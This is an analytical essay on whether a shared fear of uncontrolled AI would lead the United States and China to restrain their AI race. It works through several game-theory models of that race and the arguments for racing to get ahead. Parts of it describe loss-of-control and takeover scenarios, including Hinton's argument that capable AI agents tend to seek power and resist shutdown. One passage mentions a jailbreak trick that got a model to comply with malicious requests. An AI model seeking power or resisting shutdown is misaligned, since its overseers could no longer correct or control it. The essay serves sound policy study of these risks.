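# Would a shared danger from AI push rival states toward restraint?

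## The claim that AI danger would restrain rival states

The common-enemy hypothesis is the claim that rivals who see the same outside danger will reduce their conflict and act together against it. Ronald Reagan put a version of it to Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, with an alien invasion as the danger. In recent years, some scientists, columnists and diplomats have applied it to AI. They expect the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to cooperate once both governments see that the technology could escape human control, and some also expect the two countries to show restraint.

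Developers of modern AI systems write programs that learn their behaviour from data, and they cannot fully predict what the programs will learn. Alignment means making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The worst fears concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. A state is racing when it sacrifices some safety to develop AI as fast as possible and get ahead of a rival. Restraint is a state's choice to slow, limit or halt risky development, which requires more than talking about a slowdown.

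### Who makes the claim

The best-known proponent of this claim is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the learning programs behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the risks, and made this argument the same month. In the PBS interview *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said that machines taking over would threaten the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, just as a global nuclear war did. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said that "we're all in the same boat", since everybody loses a nuclear war. But he was also pessimistic, and in remarks that MIT Sloan reported in 2023, he called the development of AI inevitable in a world where countries such as the United States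 and China compete.

His fullest statement came in July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*. He argued that an AI much smarter than people will be able to wipe them out whatever its makers do, so human survival depends on its not wanting to, and nobody knows how to ensure that. But all countries could work together on the problem, he said, because even the Soviet Union and America "collaborated on preventing a nuclear war" at the height of the Cold War.

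One of the hosts, Sir Richard Dearlove, took this as a case for something like a global disarmament treaty. Hinton disagreed for two reasons. He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI has so many good uses that nobody will give it up. He also said that monitoring a treaty would require access to all of a rival's servers, which no country will grant. So in 2025 Hinton, whose name is most often attached to the hypothesis, was predicting joint research but saw no chance of stopping AI development.

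Hinton told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that each country would do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results, because no country wants AI to take over and each would be glad to pass on a good method. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, an account of the same Shanghai conference by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he ruled out much cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos, where interests clash. He also said, according to RT, that "rational" nations should find it fairly easy to work together against a takeover, but that the United States might find it difficult under its current administration.

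By September 2026 Hinton supported restraint outright, endorsing a British bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to a Russian translation of a Daily Mail article, *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026). More than 135 parliamentarians had backed the campaign, by the count of ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the bill. Hinton called it extremely reckless to build superintelligence while scientists have no consensus on whether anyone can control it. His position changed less than it seems, since the bill leaves specialised AI alone. His support for a ban in Britain also doesn't mean he expects the United States and China to agree to one.

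The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), predicted that AI would make the two countries compete fiercely and also cooperate more deeply than they ever have, and wrote that "they will have no choice". He developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and they call this mixture "co-opetition". Their argument rests on fears that AI systems may go rogue, that criminals and terrorists may get hold of very powerful tools, and that trade may collapse because neither country will trust the other's goods once every product contains AI. As an example of the last fear, Friedman describes a Chinese artificial hip that constantly collects data about its owner's body, and says he would refuse to have it implanted without a common set of rules.

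Unlike the fear of rogue AI, the fear about trade is a fear of the other country, and it would remain even if every AI system obeyed its makers perfectly. So only part of Friedman's case is an instance of the common-enemy hypothesis.

Friedman proposes a "trust adjudicator", a component inside every AI system that would check each action before the system took it. It would check the action against the country's existing laws, such as those on theft and murder, and against widely held moral beliefs where no law applies. American and Chinese working groups would work out the technical, legal and diplomatic details, on the model of US–Soviet arms control. Friedman acknowledges that neither government will be eager to impose constraints that slow its own industry, and that private companies around the world build AI, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over. He also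 grants that the plan "may be impossible", which fits awkwardly with his claim that there is "no choice". At most he has shown that both countries have a reason to cooperate, and states often fail to act on the reasons they have.

Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes the most modest version of the claim in GCSP's essay *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (August 2026). He argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this common instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals "to the table". He supports a light global compact with agreed definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together, but does not ask for a halt.

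### Degrees of cooperation

These writers are predicting different things, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another. It helps to sort cooperation by how much it costs the states involved:

- Talks. Officials or scientists meet, exchange views and perhaps share research. Nobody has to change what they build.
- Warning lines. Each side can quickly tell the other about an accident or an attack. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line of this kind for serious AI incidents.
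- Safety rules. Both governments make their developers test, secure or monitor AI systems, or forbid certain uses.
- A slowdown. Both sides build less, or build later, than they could have.

A slowdown in AI development always counts as restraint. Safety rules count only when they stop a developer from doing something it would otherwise have done, and many are too weak to do that. Talks and hotlines don't count, because two countries can maintain both while developing AI as fast as they can.

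Hinton's 2025 research exchange counts as a form of talks, though an ambitious one. Friedman and Greminger want safety rules, and Friedman's are far more intrusive. None of the three predicts that the two rivals will slow down, though people often cite the shared-danger hypothesis as a reason to expect them to.

Cooperation that requires little sacrifice might still lead to cooperation that requires more. In a July 2025 conference interview that appears in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton pointed out that the United States and China each fear losing an arms race to the other. He described joint work on the existential threat as the "thin end of a wedge" that might ease the problem. He could be right, but a hotline doesn't require either side to give up a lead, so a government's willingness to install one is weak evidence about whether it would do so.

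### Enemy, hazard or joint goal

The phrase "common enemy" also covers several situations. In social psychology, an ingroup is a group a person feels part of, and an outgroup is one the person sees as other. Most American officials presumably see Americans as their ingroup and China as an outgroup. In the most hopeful form of the hypothesis, machines would become the outgroup, and the United States and China would end up on the same side.

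That story needs an enemy with intentions. An enemy adapts to defences and can make a separate deal with one of the rivals, so each has a reason to suspect the other. A hazard, such as a flood or a virus, has no intentions. It cannot bargain or take sides, and nobody can rally a population around hatred of it, though the people it threatens can blame one another for it. A third case is what psychologists call a superordinate goal, something that two groups both want but neither can reach alone. It need not involve danger. For example, two villages may want a bridge that neither can afford, and their need for each other's help brings them together.

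Uncontrolled AI has something of all three. In the Digital Watch interview, Hinton argues for treating it as an enemy even if it has no malice. An AI agent has to set itself intermediate goals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. More power helps with almost any goal, and a switched-off agent achieves nothing, so a capable agent will tend to seek power and resist shutdown, whatever its makers asked it to do. Hinton still spoke of alien beings and new species in a November 2026 American television interview, which the Chinese outlet 观察者网 translated in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Mundie also speaks of "a new species" in Friedman's column.

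The trouble with comparing AI to invaders from space is that each rival would build its own advanced AI, in its own data centres, hoping to command it. Invaders would offer neither superpower an advantage, but until control actually fails, a government is likely to regard its own systems as an asset and the other side's as a threat.

Others compare AI to a hazard. Yang (2026) does so in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, and most of the precedents in Greminger's GCSP essay are hazards, including ozone depletion and infectious disease. The pathogen comparison suits an accident that crosses borders regardless of whose laboratory it began in. But it leaves out the prospect of dominating the world with AI, which no state expected from the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer.

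Alignment research does not strictly need two countries, since one could discover a method and publish it for everyone's benefit. But preventing an AI takeover is a joint goal, because every country able to build a dangerous system has to apply the method, and a single failure might be enough for a takeover. Hinton's 2025 proposal covers the research, which is the easier part. Even so, countries will share their research freely only if a method for making AI benevolent does not also make it more powerful.

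On balance, uncontrolled AI looks most like a hazard that the rivals are creating themselves and that could later behave like an enemy. Evidence from groups that faced an outside attacker may therefore not apply to it. Hinton's own precedent, the Cold War, is more similar, but the superpowers had no common enemy. The danger was what they might do to each other, and they cooperated to avoid a war that both would lose.

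### Five links that can fail

For a shared danger to produce lasting restraint, several things have to go right in turn:

1. Both sides see the danger. Hinton doubts that they do: politicians have not really grasped the threat, he said in the interview that 观察者网 translated. Mundie, who takes part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, often senses more worry on the Chinese side than in much of US industry and government. Surveys and official statements are the obvious evidence here.
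2. Both see it as common to them. A government can be frightened of AI and still locate the danger in the rival's AI. Just before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, PBS News, in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), reported that each country sees the other as the problem. Official statements bear on this link too, as do experiments on whether a threat softens or hardens hostility between groups, and on what happens when hostile groups have to work together.
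3. Both prefer joint restraint to victory. Leaders may accept that AI endangers everyone and gamble on winning anyway. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," Trump said in July 2026, in remarks that Greminger quotes in the GCSP essay. Game theory can show how large the prize and how small the perceived risk must be for the gamble to look worthwhile. It cannot say what leaders actually believe about either.
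4. Each believes the other will hold back. A state that would gladly slow down in company may still refuse to do so alone. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) treat distrust as the main thing to overcome, and Hinton's point about servers explains part of why it persists. Game theory is relevant again, along with laboratory games played for money and the history of Cold War agreements.
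5. The arrangement lasts. One side may cheat, a new leader may tear up the deal, or the danger may seem to have passed. The best evidence is historical, and concerns what became of cooperation between states after their common enemy had gone.

Because all five links must hold, lasting restraint can be unlikely even if each link is likely. If each has a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of lasting restraint is about one in three. These numbers are only an illustration, and the links may well support one another. For example, a frightening accident could make both governments take the danger seriously and make each more willing to believe that the other does.

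More limited forms of cooperation need fewer links. Two governments can set up a warning line while both still intend to win, if each worries about accidents and expects the other to answer. Safety rules that burden developers little may also survive considerable rivalry. A slowdown lasting years needs all five links, and the preference for joint restraint over victory is the one that even Friedman, the most confident of the three, does not find in either capital.

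## What game theory says about racing under a shared risk

Two governments that fear uncontrolled AI might still race, either because each prefers to take the risk or because each expects the other to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two reasons.

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can therefore last even when it is terrible for everyone in it.

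### Dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call silence cooperation and betrayal defection. If AI is like this, each state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, and a promise to stop is worthless because each side would do better by breaking it.

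*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a current version of this view. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows capability growth, so a state that does more than the minimum loses ground, and both states end up doing only the minimum. The reasoning is valid, but the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat as an immediate risk and misalignment as a later one. The omission makes the model a poor guide to what states would do if they feared a catastrophe.

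The alternative is the assurance game, or stag hunt, which goes back to a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. A hare runs past, which any hunter could catch alone. A hunter who trusts the others will stay, because a share of the deer is better than a hare. If he suspects they will leave, he should take the hare. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the story in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain how states that would all prefer peace and fewer weapons can still arm against each other.

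An assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both sides cooperate and one in which both defect. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation, and neither gains by defecting if the other cooperates. But each needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and think a race to superintelligence would be one.

The common-enemy hypothesis holds only if the AI race is a stag hunt or a game that favors cooperation even more. A large enough shared danger can make it such a game.

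### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

Racing can also end in catastrophe, which costs both states an amount C, whoever built the AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. The expected payoffs for one of the states are then:

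| What happens | Payoff | C = 3 | C = 8 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival holds | 1 − 0.10C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| It holds, the rival races | −0.10C | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 0.15C | 0.05 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

At C = 3 this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds, a state gets 0.7 by racing and 0.5 by holding. If its rival races, it gets 0.05 by racing and −0.3 by holding. Both states therefore race, even though both know about the danger, and each gets 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both held.

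At C = 8 it is an assurance game. Racing against a rival that holds now brings only 0.2, so a state does better by holding too. But a state that expects its rival to race is still slightly better off racing too, at −0.7 instead of −0.8.

At C = 12, holding is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Even if the rival raced, joining in would add too much risk for too small a chance of winning. Both states would therefore hold without needing a treaty or even trust.

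The game changes at C = 5 and again at C = 10. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. If a state believes its rival will hold with probability p, its average payoff is 0.5p − 0.10C(1 − p) from holding and (1 − 0.10C)p + (0.5 − 0.15C)(1 − p) from racing. Holding is at least as good when p is 10/C − 1 or more. At C = 6, a state should hold only if it puts p at 0.67 or higher, while at C = 8 a p of 0.25 is enough. Greater danger therefore removes the temptation to cheat and also reduces the amount of trust that restraint requires.

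The winner's advantage matters as much as the danger. If the winner got 0.75 and the loser 0.25, the two switches would come at C = 2.5 and C = 5, half the original values.

The size of C is a judgement about values, and the result in the example depends on C multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. A leader who thought the probabilities were a tenth as large, 1% and 1.5%, would stop facing a dilemma only at C = 50. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar calculation with slightly different payoffs. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The author considers nine conservative because the catastrophe would probably mean extinction.

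That seems right for humanity as a whole, but governments may weigh the outcomes differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from three writers on AI strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if the alternative were falling behind. If an official regards defeat as nearly as bad as extinction, C is small, and the race stays a dilemma however many people the catastrophe would kill.

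### How the danger entered the models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, but it chooses its level of safety, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20% risk. The model also includes enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds.

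Two bitter rivals, with enmity at 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if capability varies over the same range as safety and neither knows how capable anyone is. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two rivals that are only half as hostile, it is zero. Surprisingly, when each of the two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk.

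This model explains well how rivalry creates danger, but it is less useful for understanding how danger changes rivalry, because its payoffs can't go below 0. A team scores 0 for a disaster, 1 for its own success and something in between for a rival's success, so a disaster can never make it lose more than the prize was worth. The model therefore can't be used to study what happens when the catastrophe becomes ten times worse.

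Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, removed the floor. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of coming first, but less than an even one. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from catastrophe. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma when

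(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, their name for what is here the assurance game, when c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by cheating: the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the winner's advantage. The worked example is a special case. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0, the left side is 0.5, which is also a 10% chance of losing 5, so the switch comes at C = 5.

But the RAND model has no equivalent of C = 12. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is racing bears it anyway and may as well try to win. If the worked example also had a 10% risk for a joint race, a country would hold back only if it put the probability of its rival holding back at 5/C or more. That threshold is 0.63 at C = 8 and 0.42 at C = 12, and it never reaches zero, so two states that distrust each other enough would keep racing however great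 the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if a second racer added to the risk.

They also consider a longer contest, in which the countries choose again each round and AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, both earn ordinary returns from gradual progress. If the chance of arrival is 5% a round, they can expect 19 rounds of these returns, and if it is 50%, only one. Countries that expect many rounds can keep a deal even where a single round would be a dilemma, because each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. This works only if ordinary returns are better when both go slowly than when both race, which is doubtful for AI, since fast development also brings products and revenue before AGI arrives. And as long as the prize outweighs the danger, the threat weakens as AGI gets closer, which is probably when people will fear AGI most.

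In a newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why greater danger might not deter

Two papers from May 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions about what happens as the danger grows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence becomes rational for self-interested states once they fear a loss of control enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. The algebra in both papers can be correct because they describe different situations.

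Roussel and colleagues have two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe win, as in the worked example. They find four "strategic worlds":

- Preemption. The feared cost is low and both states race.
- Trust. This is the assurance game. Both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
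- Safe Harmony. The feared cost is so high that both pause.
- Subversion. The leading state pauses, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty move from Preemption to Trust when the cost reaches about 1.6, and from Trust to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If technical uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues attribute the effect of uncertainty to neither side being sure it can win at all. In the equations, uncertainty lowers the thresholds because skimping on safety gives a smaller advantage. A state far behind is harder to restrain than an equal. It keeps racing until the cost passes about 4, because cutting corners can multiply its small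 chance of winning more than fourfold.

They also argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, polls, AI summits and new government safety institutes. Summits and institutes are cheap, though, and don't show that the feared cost has passed any of these thresholds. (Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. That has no bearing on the equations, but it may have some on how they read the trend.)

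Tan starts later in the story, when the race is on and a state could deploy AGI now. The state can go first, as the leader, or let its rival do so and become the follower. Call V the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of building it, D the cost of catastrophe to each side and S the follower's share of the prize. Then

leading brings (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

following brings SπV − (1 − π)D.

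The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

In an invented example, an AI has a 90% chance of being safe, building it costs 9, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each state, and the winner takes the AI's full value. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy if the AI is worth more than 10, but the state that deploys expects an overall gain only if the AI is worth more than about 21. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With an AI worth 15, a state expects to lose 5.5 by deploying and 10 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the threshold for deploying stays at 10, while the break-even point rises to about 121. The greater danger therefore deters neither state and widens the range in which they deploy at an expected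 loss. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not restrain the racers by itself. It could even hurry them if each thinks its own AI would be safer than the rival's.

The same cancellation occurs in the worked example if the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk. Racing then brings 0.5 − 0.10C and holding brings −0.10C, so racing is better by 0.5 whatever C is. This result depends on several assumptions, each of which is open to question.

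The most important assumption is that the race cannot be called off. Tan compares leading with following, but compares neither with a world in which nobody deploys. Suppose that world is worth 0 to each state. A state with an AI worth 15 then gets 0 if both states wait, and −5.5 if it deploys. Two states that trusted each other would both wait, even deep inside the suicide region. The region therefore looks a lot like a stag hunt in which Tan has assumed that the other hunter has already abandoned the hunt. Tan acknowledges this, and contrasts the model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who describe the choice before the race begins.

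Tan also assumes that one state's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, but for an odd reason: in their model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it wins, its AI is perfectly safe. Between equals with little technical uncertainty, a pausing state beats a racing one about 18% of the time, which cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. This describes very careful development better than a moratorium, because a state that really stopped would have no chance of winning. If their equations reflected this, the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out for a state facing a racer, as it does for Tan. Safe Harmony would disappear, though Trust would remain. Their case for a joint moratorium between states that trust each other is therefore much stronger than their case for stopping alone.

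There are two better reasons to think that a second racer adds risk. The first is that more than one uncontrolled AI might be able to cause a catastrophe. In a comment under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author says that if a loser's AI can also cause one, pausing becomes the only equilibrium once the chance of doom is high enough. The second is that a pursuer puts pressure on the leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to full safety. A lead of 0.2 gives an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 gives 40%, so a state that dropped back would make its rival's AI safer. These reasons make Tan's exact cancellation look too strong, but nobody knows how much risk a second racer adds. If it is only a little, C must be enormous before a state would stop alone.

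The size of the prize divides the two papers less than one might expect. Tan's result does depend on the winner taking nearly everything. In the invented example, promising the follower about a third of the prize would close the suicide region, or nearly half if the catastrophe were ten times worse. But Roussel and colleagues find room for a moratorium even when the winner takes all. Here the models agree on something useful: the smaller the winner's advantage, the easier restraint becomes. (Tan's other remedy, making whoever deploys first post collateral worth twice the cost of ruin to one side, is one that Tan admits nobody could afford.)

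The timing of a warning shot therefore matters a great deal. If an accident persuades both governments that C is 8 and not 3 while they are still deciding, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, and each will hold back if it sees at least a one-in-four chance that the other will too. The same accident during a final sprint might change nothing. Tan sees support for the cancellation effect in the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. That is weak evidence, because governments that didn't believe the experts would have done the same. Tan also grants that a disaster could encourage restraint indirectly, by frightening governments into sharing the prize or penalising unsafe deployment. Abraham and colleagues mention another route, in which small accidents cause a public backlash that slows the racer down and makes racing less rewarding.

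### What the models leave out

Between the two switches, the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other, yet these models don't include inspection. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared incentives will produce cooperation only if the two countries can check each other's behaviour. Checking could also make a race worse. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while it shows that the rival is far from finishing, but to set off a sprint once it shows that the rival is close. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge of capabilities increases risk. Ideally an inspector would learn whether a country is holding back without learning how good its AI is, but the evidence for both may be on the same servers, which Hinton expects no country to open. Rendall and colleagues argue that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available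 hardware in the long run, which would give inspectors far more places to search.

In the basic versions of these models, both states also have the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that one government puts C at 12 and the other puts it at 3. The more worried state holds back, while the other races and wins. A government that foresees this has a reason to hide how worried it is.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments direct their firms, but firms may influence what governments believe. At C = 8, a government that sees a 30% chance of Chinese restraint should hold, and one that sees a 20% chance should race, so lobbyists would not have to shift official opinion very far to change the decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" built and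 promoted almost all of the story that China is racing, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. There is some evidence for a Chinese race, since Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's roadmap is not a government's decision, and the American government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

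States in these models have only two moves, but real states could also sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless research, but they think one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Finally, people within a state can have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party is also trying to win the next election. A leader might get credit for winning the race within one term and leave the catastrophe to a successor, which would make C smaller for the leader than for the country. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that people in power may want superintelligence quickly because it could save them from ageing and death. Public fear could instead discourage racing by turning voters against it. The equations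 also depend on players calculating correctly, which researchers can test by having people play for real money.

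## Believing that AI can be made safe as a reason to race

In the worked example, both states thought AI was equally dangerous whoever built it. Many people who want to win the race reject that assumption. They agree that uncontrolled AI could be a disaster, but they think their own side would be more careful and so should build it first.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays. He describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem. He worries that time will be short, because AI that helps to build better AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that only "a healthy lead" would leave room for caution. A country two years ahead could delay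 for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment. He expects that a country only two months ahead would race on regardless.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar plan the same year in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", or alliance, and credited the idea to RAND. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, allied countries would expand their AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI.

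Amodei has since put more emphasis on the purpose of the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he calls misalignment a real but not inevitable risk, and calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thinks the democracies can still slow down slightly if they deny China chips and the machines that make them. This would give them a buffer of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build more carefully.

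The chip controls matter to this argument because they let a state widen its lead without speeding up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to skip safety measures, and argues that talks with China about safety would go best from a position of strength.

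### Unequal fears in the two-state example

Suppose each state puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it wins the race and 20% if its rival wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each puts the overall risk at 11%. The rest of the example is unchanged, with C as the loss each state would suffer in a catastrophe.

| What happens | Payoff | C = 8 | C = 12 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
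| Both hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival holds | 1 − 0.02C | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 |
| It holds, the rival races | −0.20C | −1.6 | −2.4 | −10 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 0.11C | −0.38 | −0.82 | −5 |

If the rival races, a state gets −0.20C by holding and 0.5 − 0.11C by racing, so racing is better by 0.5 + 0.09C, which is 1.22 at C = 8 and 5 at C = 50. The 0.5 is its even chance of the prize, and the 0.09C is the value of a chance to replace an AI it distrusts with one it trusts. In the original example, a state that feared catastrophe enough would hold even if its rival raced. Here the state does better by racing however much it fears catastrophe, and its reason to race grows with its fear.

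Joint restraint is also harder to reach. If its rival holds, a state now does better by racing as long as C is below 25, up from 5 in the original example. Above 25 this becomes an assurance game, but a state should hold only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold is at least 0.82 + 4.5/C. That threshold is 0.91 at C = 50 and never falls below 0.82, whereas in the original example 0.25 was enough at C = 8.

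One state with these beliefs is enough to prevent mutual restraint. At C = 12, a rival with the original fears would hold whatever the confident state did, but the confident state would still race, because its payoff would be 0.76 instead of 0.5. If both states hold these beliefs, at least one of them is wrong, since each puts at 20% the risk that the other puts at 2%. If the true figure is 20% for both, they would be running a 20% risk while each believed it was 11%.

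Amodei described something close to this in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, offers some evidence that they take less care over safety than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. A US government testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But this is mostly evidence about misuse. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still be hard to control, so neither figure is much help in judging who could control a superintelligence.

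### Whether a lead would buy safety

The 2% figure is most plausible for a state with time to spare, and racers themselves say that a close race would destroy the margin for safety. If hurrying raises the two risks to 15% and 25%, the joint race carries a 20% risk, the same as when a rival races alone at its own pace, and the advantage of racing when the rival also races is 0.5 at every C. If hurrying raises the risks more than that, danger starts to favour holding. So the argument is strongest for a country that already has a long lead. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", well short of the one to two years it wanted.

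Katzke and Futerman doubt that even a long lead would help much. They grant the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that such an AI would probably have to improve abruptly and outclass every other advanced AI as well as every army. If it improved gradually, rivals would keep up, or would see the danger coming and attack or steal it. Abrupt improvement, however, leaves very little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still control the next. If control failed, the state would face something stronger than any military. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is. They claim only that loss of control is more likely, and worse, if AI is powerful enough to make the race worth winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks why we should assume that the United States will still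 control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

This is a good argument against the 2% figure. If the risk were 20% no matter who won, racing against a rival that held back would stop being worthwhile at C = 2.5, a tenth of the previous value. But racers can answer that the leader could pause partway through the abrupt improvement and use its AI systems to work on alignment. Whether that is realistic depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and whether a government would stop in the middle of it.

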